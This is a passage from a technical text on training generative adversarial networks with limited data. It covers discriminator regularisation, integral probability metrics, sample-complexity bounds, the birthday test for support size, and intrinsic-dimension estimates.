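$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[(f(x)-\alpha_F)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[(f(x)-\alpha_R)^2\big].$$

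This pulls the outputs on real images towards the average output on generated images, and the outputs on generated images towards the average on real ones. The original loss still pushes the two apart, so the result is a compromise. With the Wasserstein loss, we can work out the best output at a single point, as for the original discriminator. If only real samples lie near the point, the best output is $\alpha_F+1/(2\lambda)$, and if only generated ones do, it is $\alpha_R-1/(2\lambda)$. Even a discriminator that has memorised everything can therefore separate the two averages by no more than $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 1.67 at $\lambda=0.3$. Where both kinds of sample occur, the best output increases linearly with the ordinary optimal score $D^*$.

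The penalty thus limits how confident the discriminator can be about a memorised sample, but does not stop it from memorising. Tseng and colleagues prove that, with a single running average, the generator then minimises a multiple of the LeCam divergence:

$$\Delta(P,Q)=\int\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}\,dx$$

It ranges from 0 to 2, which limits the effect of very inaccurate density ratios. The multiple becomes negative if $\lambda$ is too large, and values above 0.5 made the results worse in the paper's tests on CIFAR-10.

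With a tenth of CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced BigGAN's FID from 48.08 to 35.23. DiffAugment alone reached 23.34, and the two together reached 16.69. On 1,000 FFHQ images, the penalty reduced StyleGAN2's FID from 72.07 to 63.16, while ADA alone reached 23.27 and the two together reached 21.70. Augmentation is the stronger remedy when data are very scarce, and the penalty is a useful addition. The penalty also did no harm on the full FFHQ dataset, where ADA can make results worse. *Deceive D* (2021), however, reports that the penalty needs careful manual tuning and had no obvious benefit on its own with limited data.

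### Limited-data training since 2021

Much of the later work reuses ADA's overfitting measure to control something other than image transformations. *Deceive D* uses it to decide how often to present generated images as real, which keeps the discriminator from becoming too confident. This improved StyleGAN2 on limited and full datasets, and with limited data it also improved on ADA. Ni and colleagues use the measure, with a threshold of 0.5, to control how strongly the discriminator simplifies its internal features. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes other variants, including one that adds more noise to the images as overfitting increases.

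The methods of 2020 and 2021 were still standard in 2025. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses LeCam regularisation in all its GAN experiments, with $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.3. Its baseline for two difficult datasets, the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist-19 and the small AnimalFace dataset, is BigGAN with both LeCam regularisation and DiffAugment. Adding another regulariser to this baseline improved the quality and variety of its images.

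## Choosing how much the discriminator can tell apart

Augmentation and output penalties make memorising harder, but the discriminator can still compute almost any function. A more direct approach is to restrict which functions it can compute. A restricted discriminator needs fewer samples, but it also misses some real differences, and the generator gets no signal to correct them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named this conflict in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*. The set of allowed functions has to be large enough to distinguish the real distribution from all others and small enough that results on a sample carry over to new data.

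### Integral probability metrics

The Wasserstein distance came from a critic whose slope never exceeds 1. Replacing that condition with any other class of functions $\mathcal F$ gives an integral probability metric (IPM):

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(x)]\,\Big|$$

This is the largest difference in average score that any function in the class can produce. Adding functions to the class can only increase it.

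At one extreme, $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1. This gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that it is the only f-divergence that is also an IPM, apart from trivial cases. The paper also points out that we cannot estimate this distance by simply replacing $P$ and $Q$ with samples. The class includes discriminators that memorise every sample, so the estimate is 1 even when the distributions are identical, and any useful class has to exclude these discriminators.

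### Three classes and a million samples

A discriminator that can be **any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1** measures the Wasserstein distance. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ samples leave gaps about $n^{-1/d}$ wide, and probability has to move roughly that far to get from the full distribution to the samples. Sriperumbudur and colleagues derive this rate for the error of the estimated Wasserstein distance when $d$ is above 2. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the error cannot shrink faster for a distribution of dimension $d$.

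**The unit ball of a kernel space.** Choose a kernel such as $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2s^2}$, which measures how similar two points are at a length scale $s$. The class consists of weighted sums of such kernels, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The resulting IPM is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its best critic needs no training, because it is proportional to the average similarity of $x$ to the real samples minus its average similarity to the generated ones. The distance also has a closed form:

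$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where $X,X'$ are independent samples from $P$ and $Y,Y'$ from $Q$. For this kernel, the average squared MMD between a distribution and $n$ samples from it is $(1-\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')])/n$. That is at most $1/n$, so the error is at most about $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension.

**Networks of bounded size.** Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, call the IPM of such a class the neural net distance. For one fixed discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, the average score over $n$ samples misses the true average by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. A network with $w$ weights has infinitely many settings, but a grid of about $(L/\epsilon)^w$ settings comes close to all of them, where $L$ depends on how fast the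 output changes with the weights. The chance that any setting on the grid misses is at most the product of these two numbers, which is small once

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{w\,\log(L/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the error is about $\sqrt{w/n}$. The table compares the three classes at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, with all constants set to 1.

| Allowed functions | Sampling error | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
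|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant at most 1 | $n^{-1/d}$ | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Unit ball of a kernel space | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Networks with 10,000 weights | $\sqrt{w/n}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row is more optimistic than it looks, because 10,000 weights make a very small discriminator. A single fully connected unit on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 weights, so 10,000 are enough for only three units. If a discriminator has more weights than there are training images, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, which fits the memorisation seen in BigGAN. Size can also be measured by the norms of the weight matrices. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) gives matching upper and lower bounds that depend on these norms, so keeping the weights small is another way to restrict the class.

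### A small error is no help if the gap is smaller

The sampling error of 0.001 in the MMD row is good only if the distances to be measured are larger than that, and in high dimensions they can be far smaller. Take two normal distributions with unit variance whose means are 2 apart along one axis, and a kernel of width $s=1$. Their MMD is 0.75 in one dimension, 0.063 in ten and $1.2\times10^{-12}$ in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are so far apart that the kernel is almost zero. Even with a million samples from each distribution, an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD in that case has a random error about seven times the true value.

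A wider kernel fixes this example. With $s=14$, the MMD in a hundred dimensions is 0.11, and a few dozen samples are enough to detect the shift. But a wide kernel can average out fine detail, even in one dimension. Suppose the generated data follow a standard normal curve, and the real data follow the same curve with a ripple that raises and lowers it by up to half, repeating every 0.5 units. A critic that computes $\sin(4\pi x)$ would find the ripple with a few hundred samples. A kernel of width 1 gives an MMD of about $10^{-12}$, which would take roughly $10^{24}$ samples to detect. *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses* (Singh, Uppal and colleagues, 2018) calls MMD a very weak metric for this reason.

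The Wasserstein distance has the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues consider a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ per coordinate, so samples lie about 1 unit from the origin. They prove that the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a sample drawn from it is at least 1.1 for any sample size polynomial in $d$.

With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples from this distribution at $d=1{,}000$, the closest real–generated pair is about 1.24 apart. A critic can therefore score every real sample 0.6 and every generated one −0.6 without its slope exceeding 1, so the estimated distance is at least 1.2 even though the generator is perfect. A generator that always outputs the origin would get a lower estimated distance of 1. The samples are so far apart that the Lipschitz limit does not stop the critic from memorising which ones are real.

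### What a bounded network fails to notice

Arora and colleagues' bound on $n$ is good news for training, since a generator that matches the training sample in neural net distance also matches the real distribution in that distance. But the bound also applies to a generator that only replays the sample. Once $n$ is about $w\log(L/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$, no discriminator in the class can tell the full distribution from a fixed list of $n$ images by a margin of more than $\epsilon$. The generator can therefore match the real distribution to within this margin with a small support, or limited number of different outputs. Giving the discriminator more real data does not help, because its size sets the limit.

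This list can be any sample from the real distribution, not just the training images, so a search for near-copies of the training set could miss the problem.

The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training finds it. With a million weights and $\epsilon=0.1$, the list has about 100 million images even without the logarithmic factor, far more than most training sets contain. Experiments are needed to determine whether real GANs have small supports.

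### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate the size of the support from how soon a generator repeats itself. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. In the same way, $s$ samples from $N$ equally likely images form about $s^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/N$. The chance of at least one duplicate is then about $1-e^{-s^2/2N}$, which reaches one half at $s\approx1.18\sqrt N$. The test goes as follows:

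1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches, and find the batch size at which half of them contain a duplicate.

Arora and Zhang take $s^2$ as a rough estimate of the support size. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, they compared pixels directly, because the faces are centred and aligned. For DCGAN, half of the batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate, which suggests a support size of at most 160,000. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise, needed batches of about 1,000 for the same duplicate rate, which suggests a support size of about a million. The duplicated faces differed from their nearest training images, so these generators were not just copying their training data.

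A mixture of three DCGANs, a method Arora and colleagues had proposed, did no better than a single DCGAN on this test. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five had raised the Inception Score, which uses a pretrained classifier to measure image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A higher Inception Score therefore does not guarantee a larger support.

Variety also differed between classes. A Stacked GAN trained on CIFAR-10 produced duplicates in batches of 50 for cars or frogs, but only in batches of 500 for ships or deer. By the $s^2$ rule, the generator could generate about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset.

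To test whether the discriminator was responsible, Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs on faces with discriminators of eight sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. The narrowest discriminator had 16 channels in its first layer, and the widest had 128 and about 64 times as many weights. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. The theory suggests this pattern, but Arora and Zhang describe the experiment as crude, and it covers only one architecture and one dataset.

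Duplicates can also come from a fault other than a small support. A generator that produces one image 10 per cent of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if its other output is extremely varied. Judging duplicates by eye can also mislead, because two photographs of the same person may look like duplicates. CelebA has only about 11,000 people, so a batch of 400 real photographs contains about seven pairs showing the same person. Running the test on held-out real images too gives a baseline. The test also needs sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it to the blurry faces from a variational autoencoder, and on photographs of bedrooms the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern.

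### What minimax rates prove about GANs

A different line of work asks how well a GAN could do if training always found the best generator. Let $\beta$ be the smoothness of the real density and $\gamma$ the smoothness of the functions in $\mathcal F$. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, shows that the best possible worst-case error, measured by the IPM of $\mathcal F$, is of order

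$$n^{-\frac{\beta+\gamma}{2\beta+d}}\quad\text{or}\quad n^{-1/2},\ \text{whichever is larger.}$$

Singh and colleagues proved the same rate and extended it to other classes. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the familiar rate for density estimation, and $\gamma=1$ gives the rate for the Wasserstein distance. Here are the errors for a million samples, again with constants set to 1.

| Density | Distance | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
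|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothness | Wasserstein | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| $\beta=2$ | Wasserstein | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| $\beta=2$ | Total variation | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Any | IPM with $\gamma\ge d/2$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The last row requires discriminator functions of smoothness 50 at $d=100$. Functions that smooth cannot respond to fine detail, so the error is small for the same reason as with MMD.

*Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard, 2023) constructs generator and discriminator networks that reach these rates, up to powers of $\log n$, for data with a smooth density on a smooth surface. The $d$ in the paper's rate is the dimension of the surface, not the number of pixels. The paper also covers data whose support has corners or crossings, but only with a discriminator class that nobody could compute in practice.

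GANs can converge faster than some classical methods. Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*, study densities that are smooth in some places and rough in others. A kernel density estimate with one fixed width converges below the best possible rate on these densities, because no single width suits every region. A suitably regularised GAN reaches that rate, and its advantage grows with the dimension.

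So in some settings the adversarial method needs almost no more data than the best possible estimator. The error can still be large, though. At $d=100$ and $\beta=2$, even the best possible estimator is off by about 0.67. Singh and colleagues also show that, under fairly general conditions, producing new samples is statistically no easier than estimating the density, and they conclude that the curse of dimensionality should limit GANs as well.

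The networks may also have to be enormous. In Singh and colleagues' theorem, a discriminator that approximates functions of smoothness $\gamma$ in $d$ dimensions to accuracy $\epsilon$ has about $\epsilon^{-d/\gamma}$ weights. For the Wasserstein distance, where $\gamma=1$, an accuracy of $\epsilon=0.1$ takes about $10^{10}$ weights at $d=10$ and $10^{100}$ at $d=100$. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation.

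Liang reports that for $\gamma$ below $d/2$, estimating the distance between two unknown distributions from samples is nearly as hard as learning a distribution to that accuracy. Training with a weak loss and then evaluating the result with a strong one therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

### Flat planes as discriminators

If the densities are smooth, the discriminator can be surprisingly simple. Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Density estimation using the perceptron*, allow only functions that score 1 on one side of a flat plane and 0 on the other. The IPM is then the largest difference between the shares of the two distributions that lie on the same side of any plane. A generator that minimises it has a total variation error of order

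$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{2\beta+d+1}},$$

as long as the real and generated densities both have smoothness $\beta$. The best possible rate has $d$ in place of $d+1$, so using only planes costs about as much as one extra dimension.

The proof has two steps. A sample gives the share on every side of every plane with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Gerber and colleagues then show that smooth densities cannot differ much without some plane revealing it:

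$$\mathrm{TV}^{\frac{2\beta+d+1}{2\beta}}\;\le\;C\times(\text{largest difference across a plane})$$

The curse is now in the exponent on the left. If $\beta=2$, the total variation distance is 0.1 and $C=1$, the inequality guarantees a plane with a difference of at least 0.0002 at $d=10$, but only about $6\times10^{-27}$ at $d=100$. Gerber and colleagues prove that the exponent cannot be improved in general. In the worst case, planes are almost as good as the best discriminator because that case is already so hard at $d=100$.

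Gerber and colleagues also prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}(\log n)^{(d+1)/2}$ for mixtures of normal distributions. With a million samples, the bound is already above 1 at $d=10$, so it is of little use at practical sample sizes.

Finding the best plane is computationally hard, but averaging the squared difference over all planes gives a distance with a simple formula, the energy distance:

$$\mathcal E^2(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

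It is an MMD with a particular kernel, and it has the same guarantee as the best plane. A generator can minimise it directly by gradient descent, with no discriminator to train and no kernel width to choose. Computing it on a batch of $n$ real and $m$ generated samples takes on the order of $n^2+m^2$ operations.

The guarantee depends on both the data and the generator being smooth. Arora and colleagues' example does not contradict the result, because a generator that replays a fixed list of images has no density. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to build generators that are guaranteed to be smooth.

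### Distributions that pass every practical discriminator

Discriminators up to a certain size cannot distinguish Arora and colleagues' small-support generator from the target distribution, but a larger one might. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that using a larger discriminator may not always work. It uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography, which stretch a short string of random bits into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits.

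Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns 100 random bits into 200. There are $2^{100}$ inputs, so at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible outputs ever occur. The true distribution covers all $2^{200}$ outputs, and its Wasserstein distance from the pseudorandom distribution is large. Yet a discriminator that could tell the two apart would be an efficient test, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

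Chen and colleagues extend this to networks with continuous inputs and outputs. For a broad family of target distributions, they construct a constant-depth ReLU generator whose output stays a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target. No ReLU discriminator whose size, depth and Lipschitz constant are polynomial in the dimension can detect more than a negligible difference between the two. This holds even with unlimited data, so the obstacle is computational.

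The proof assumes the existence of local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, and several families of attack provably fail against the leading candidate. Chen and colleagues built a generator from that candidate, and a discriminator trained in the usual way could not distinguish its output from uniform noise.

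This is consistent with Gerber and colleagues' theorem, which allows the difference across the best plane to shrink exponentially with the dimension. A difference of $10^{-27}$ is not zero, but no feasible discriminator could measure it. There is also no evidence that gradient descent finds pseudorandom generators when training on photographs. But the construction does mean we can't conclude in general that a generator has learned the distribution because every discriminator we can feasibly train fails against it.

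### Picking a loss

Reweighting data or estimating a divergence requires a classifier or another f-divergence loss, not an IPM. In these cases, the way to reduce the number of samples needed is to restrict the logit to forms consistent with what is known about the density ratio.

The exact Wasserstein distance suits data with few dimensions. At $d=3$, its estimate from a million samples has an error of about 0.01. In high dimensions, a "Wasserstein" GAN uses a network with a limit on its slope, which a later section explains how to enforce. Arora and colleagues point out that this network measures a neural net distance rather than the Wasserstein distance. The $n^{-1/d}$ rate is therefore not a reason to avoid such a GAN, but the GAN can miss differences that the true Wasserstein distance would detect.

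MMD and the energy distance are attractive when real samples are scarce, because there is no discriminator to overfit. Before relying on either, it is worth measuring what it can detect:

1. Split the real data in half and compute the distance between the halves, which shows the sampling error.
2. Damage one half in a way that would matter in the generator's output, for example by removing a class or blurring the images.
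3. Compute the distance again. If it has hardly risen, the loss will not correct that fault in a generator, and it needs a different kernel or better features to compare.

Liang's analysis helps in choosing the size of a discriminator network. One part of its error bound is the largest mismatch, over all distributions the generator could produce, between the log density ratio and the closest function the discriminator can compute. A more flexible generator therefore needs a more flexible discriminator, which needs more real data.

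Held-out scores and the birthday test together indicate whether to enlarge the discriminator. If held-out real images score like training images but the generator keeps repeating images, a larger discriminator is worth trying. If held-out images score like generated ones, the discriminator is already too flexible for the data, and enlarging it is likely to make the memorisation worse. Augmentation is then a safer first step than shrinking the discriminator.

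## Lowering the dimension that the discriminator faces

Restricting the discriminator reduces the number of samples it needs, and so does reducing the dimension of its data. The calculations so far have mostly used the number of recorded values as the dimension (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), which can greatly overstate the difficulty. When a camera pans slowly across a room, nearly every pixel changes from frame to frame, but the frames lie along a curve, and the camera's angle alone identifies each one. Finding neighbours among these frames is as easy as finding them among points on a line.

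### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally. It determines how fast the local count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. If a ball of radius $r_1$ around a point holds $k_1$ samples and a ball of radius $r_2$ holds $k_2$, the intrinsic dimension there is roughly

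$$d^*=\frac{\ln(k_2/k_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

If 50 samples lie within radius 1 and 400 lie within radius 2, the estimated intrinsic dimension is $\ln(400/50)/\ln(2/1) = \ln 8/\ln 2 = 3$. The formula does not use the number of pixels.

Barua, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use an estimator that takes every neighbour's distance into account. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances from a point to its $k$ nearest samples, and $r_k$ is the largest, the estimate is

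$$\hat d=\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_i}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the number of data points within distance $r$ of a given point grows as $r^{d^*}$. For each of the point's $k$ nearest neighbours except the farthest, compute the logarithm of the farthest neighbour's distance divided by that neighbour's distance. These logarithms average about $1/d^*$, so the reciprocal of their average estimates $d^*$. When $d^*$ is large, nearly all of the $k$ neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

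For example, suppose the five nearest samples are at distances 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The logarithms of 10 divided by each distance are 0.511, 0.357, 0.223, 0.105 and 0. Their average is 0.239, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal, 4.2. Five neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, because the formula overestimates by an average factor of $k/(k-2)$, which is 1.67 here and 1.02 with 100 neighbours, and its relative random error is about $1/\sqrt k$. Averaging over many points reduces the random error. Using more neighbours reduces both errors, but the extra neighbours lie further away, where the surface may have curved.

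*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope et al., 2021) applied a closely related estimator to standard datasets, using 3 to 20 neighbours. The estimated intrinsic dimension was 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values at the usual size.

These estimates may be too low, because the estimator also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. With 100 neighbours per point and 10,000 samples drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional cube, it gives about 45 instead of 100, because the neighbourhoods are so wide that they reach the sides of the cube. The ImageNet figure is therefore good evidence that the dimension is far below 150,528, but weaker evidence that it is as low as 43.

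Noise has the opposite effect. If each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image has independent noise with standard deviation 0.01, two noisy copies of the same picture are about 0.78 apart. Hardly any neighbours are closer than that, so at this scale the estimate reflects the noise and can be very large.

The same formula can test a generator if we measure the distances from each real image to its nearest generated images. If the generated images lie away from the real ones, all these distances increase. Adding 10 to each distance in the example raises the estimate from 4.2 to 9.2. Barua and colleagues average these estimates over the real images and call the result CrossLID. In a two-dimensional test where the real data formed two clusters, CrossLID was 15.16 when the generated samples were spread far from the data, 4.78 when they covered one cluster and 2.10 when they covered both. Measuring from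 the generated images to the real ones would not reveal a missing cluster.

### Error rates that follow the intrinsic dimension

Several theorems bound a GAN's error in terms of the data's intrinsic dimension, but they define that dimension differently. Data have Minkowski dimension $d^*$ if the number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover them grows as $\epsilon^{-d^*}$. Huang and colleagues (2022) showed that, for such data, a GAN's Wasserstein error falls with the number of samples $n$ as $n^{-1/d^*}$, up to logarithmic factors, when $d^*$ is above 2. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yang, 2022), a doctoral thesis, gives the same rate for data concentrated around a set of Minkowski dimension $d^*$.

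The Minkowski dimension has the drawback that rare samples count as much as common ones. Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models*, use the Wasserstein dimension, which allows the balls to miss a small share of the probability. For a distribution on the whole numbers with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the Minkowski dimension is infinite, because no finite number of balls covers all the whole numbers. The Wasserstein dimension is 2, the smallest value that its definition allows here. With this dimension as $d^*$, Chakraborty and Bartlett prove that the Wasserstein error is at most of order $n^{-1/s}$ for any $s$ above $d^*$, under these assumptions:

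- The real samples are independent and lie in the unit cube.
- Some smooth generator reproduces the real distribution exactly.
- The discriminator can be any function with a limited slope, and is not restricted to a network.
- Training finds the best generator of a suitable size.

The proof bounds the error by the error of the best available generator plus twice the distance between the real distribution and the training sample. The second term dominates and gives the rate. But a generator that only replays the training images has an error equal to that distance, so the theorem does not guarantee anything better than replaying them. Chakraborty and Bartlett also prove a version without the smooth generator, using a generator with about as many weights as there are samples, enough to nearly interpolate them. Their lower bound shows that no method has a faster worst-case rate over all distributions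 of this dimension, including very irregular ones.

To improve on replaying the data, a theorem has to assume some smoothness. Chae (2022), in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric estimation of singular distributions*, assumes that a generator of smoothness $\beta$ produces the data, with a little noise of standard deviation $\sigma_0$ added. The Wasserstein error is then of order

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+t)}+\sigma_0,$$

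where $t$ is the intrinsic dimension of the generator's structure. With a million samples, $\beta=2$, $t=10$, negligible noise and all constants set to 1, the error is 0.14. Replaying a sample of ten-dimensional data gives 0.25, and the best rate known to Chae for methods based on likelihood gives 0.32.

Chae's $t$ can be smaller than the dimension of the surface the data lie on. If 100 coordinates are independent, each generator output needs only one noise input, so $t$ can be 1 even though the data fill a 100-dimensional volume. But the theorem requires a discriminator tailored to the generator, and Chae acknowledges that nobody could compute the one in the proof.

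### The original GAN loss learns more slowly

Kunkel and Trabs (2024), in *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs*, extend these results to the original GAN loss. They limit the slope of the discriminator's logit and assume that a generator with a limited slope can produce the data from $d^*$ noise inputs. For $d^*$ above 2, the Wasserstein error is at most of order $n^{-1/(2d^*)}$, compared with $n^{-1/d^*}$ for a Wasserstein GAN. A generator with too few noise inputs cannot reproduce the data, and one with more than it needs has a slower guaranteed rate.

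The factor of 2 comes from the shape of the logarithmic loss. When the logit $f$ is small, the GAN objective exceeds its minimum of $-\log 4$ by about

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big)-\tfrac18\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f^2]+\mathbb{E}_Q[f^2]\big).$$

Suppose that $f=s\,g$, where $g$ has mean square 1 under both distributions and its averages under them differ by $\delta$. The expression becomes $s\delta/2-s^2/4$, which reaches its maximum of $\delta^2/4$ at $s=\delta$. A difference of 0.1 therefore raises the objective by only 0.0025, whereas it would contribute 0.1 to a Wasserstein loss. Kunkel and Trabs give a simple example in which this squaring occurs, so it is not an artefact of their proof. But the slower rate is an upper bound on the error, and they do not prove that GANs with the original loss must learn this slowly.

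### Recomputing the data needed

The table below repeats the earlier calculations with the intrinsic dimension. The second column gives the number of uniform samples needed for 100 neighbours in a cube of side 0.2. The columns after it give the factor by which the data must grow to halve the Wasserstein error, according to the two guaranteed rates.

| Dimension | Total for 100 neighbours | Data multiplier, Wasserstein GAN | Data multiplier, original loss |
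|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 312,500 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 977 million | 1,024 | 1 million |
| 26 | $1.5\times10^{20}$ | 67 million | $4.5\times10^{15}$ |
| 43 | $1.1\times10^{32}$ | $8.8\times10^{12}$ | $7.7\times10^{25}$ |
| 3,072 | about $10^{2149}$ | about $10^{925}$ | about $10^{1850}$ |

Using CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension of 26 instead of its 3,072 pixel values greatly reduces the number of images needed, but that number is still $1.5\times10^{20}$, far more than anyone could collect. The 50,000 training images would provide 100 neighbours only if the dimension were below 4. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore not enough to explain why GANs work on photographs. The ratio must also be simple in some other way, or the generator must need much less than an accurate ratio at every point.

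Chakraborty and Bartlett note that the constants in their theorems may grow exponentially with the number of pixels. If the generated distribution, like the real one, is known only through samples, their proof also needs about $n^{d/d^*}$ generated samples. For $n = 50{,}000$ images with $d = 3{,}072$ values each and an intrinsic dimension of $d^* = 25$, that is about $10^{577}$. Nobody could produce that many, although they suggest that the requirement matters less in practice because generated samples are easy to produce. The requirement is probably too pessimistic, because a generator with 25 noise inputs and a limited slope can spread its output over only 25 dimensions, so far fewer samples should be enough to represent it.

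The discriminator may also have to be enormous, as in Singh and colleagues' theorem. Kunkel and Trabs's construction uses more than $10^{100}$ weights for an accuracy of 0.1 at $d=100$. A practical discriminator therefore compares samples using a much smaller set of functions than these theorems assume.

### Why thin data help the rate but break the ratio

These theorems give better rates when the data lie on a thin surface, even though two surfaces that barely meet have no usable density ratio and a perfect discriminator can separate them. This is possible because the theorems measure the error by the Wasserstein distance and limit the discriminator's slope.

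Suppose the real data lie on a line segment and the generated data lie on a parallel one 0.01 away. The density ratio is infinite on the first segment and zero on the second, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. If the slope of the logit cannot exceed 10, the logit can change by at most 0.1 between the segments, so the best discriminator gives scores of about 0.51 and 0.49. The logit still rises from the generated segment to the real one, so the generator can use its slope even though the scores do not estimate the density ratio.

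The thesis on GAN convergence makes a similar distinction for the generator. A network with fewer noise inputs than the data's intrinsic dimension can still come arbitrarily close to the data distribution in Wasserstein distance or MMD, but not in an f-divergence.

For tasks that need the ratio itself, it matters whether both distributions lie on the same surface. If they do, as may be true of photographs taken by one camera in summer and in winter, we can define both densities per unit of area on that surface. Their ratio is then finite wherever the two distributions overlap, and estimating it is a $d^*$-dimensional problem. If the surfaces differ, the true ratio is zero or infinite almost everywhere, and any finite estimate reflects the limits placed on the discriminator.

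### Many random projections

The discriminator can also work on a version of the data with fewer coordinates. *Stabilizing GAN Training with Multiple Random Projections* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Chakrabarti, 2017) trains one generator against several discriminators, each given a different random low-dimensional projection of the images. The projections stay fixed during training, and the generator's loss is the average over the discriminators.

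Projection makes the distributions harder to separate. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, each shifted by 0.5, the KL divergence was 125 nats. A random projection onto a twelfth of the dimensions keeps a twelfth of that on average, or 10.4 nats. The best classifier then misclassifies about one sample in 90, instead of one in $10^{15}$.

Each discriminator can detect only the differences that remain after its projection, so the generator has to match all the projections at once. Matching a few is not enough, since two correlated normal variables look exactly like two independent ones if we examine each variable separately. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that matching enough projections brings the full distributions close together if both are smooth.

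They tested the method on CelebA faces with 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values. Each discriminator received a single-channel 32 × 32 image, which has a twelfth as many values. Random 8 × 8 filters produced these images, so that convolutional discriminators could still process them. They compared the method with an ordinary DCGAN that had the same generator and one discriminator for the full images.

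The DCGAN's faces were best after about 40,000 steps and then got worse. With 48 projections, the faces kept improving until training ended at 100,000 steps. With 12 projections, the faces had a faint high-frequency noise, which became weaker with 24 and 48. Neyshabur and colleagues judged the faces by eye, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The improvement also required training up to 48 discriminators.

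It is also unclear why the method works on images. A random projection usually preserves the data's intrinsic dimension unless it projects to fewer dimensions than that. If faces and generated images lie on surfaces of about 26 dimensions, projecting them into 1,024 dimensions leaves those surfaces 26-dimensional, so finding enough samples near a given point is no easier. Two such surfaces would also generally not intersect in that space, so a perfect discriminator should still exist. Projection most likely helps by making the network take longer to find it.

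### Features from a pretrained network

A network trained on another task can provide more useful features than a random projection because it has learned to ignore much of the irrelevant variation in images. Barua and colleagues calculate CrossLID from such features, arguing that the inner layers of trained networks map images to low-dimensional surfaces. An autoencoder's code serves a similar purpose.

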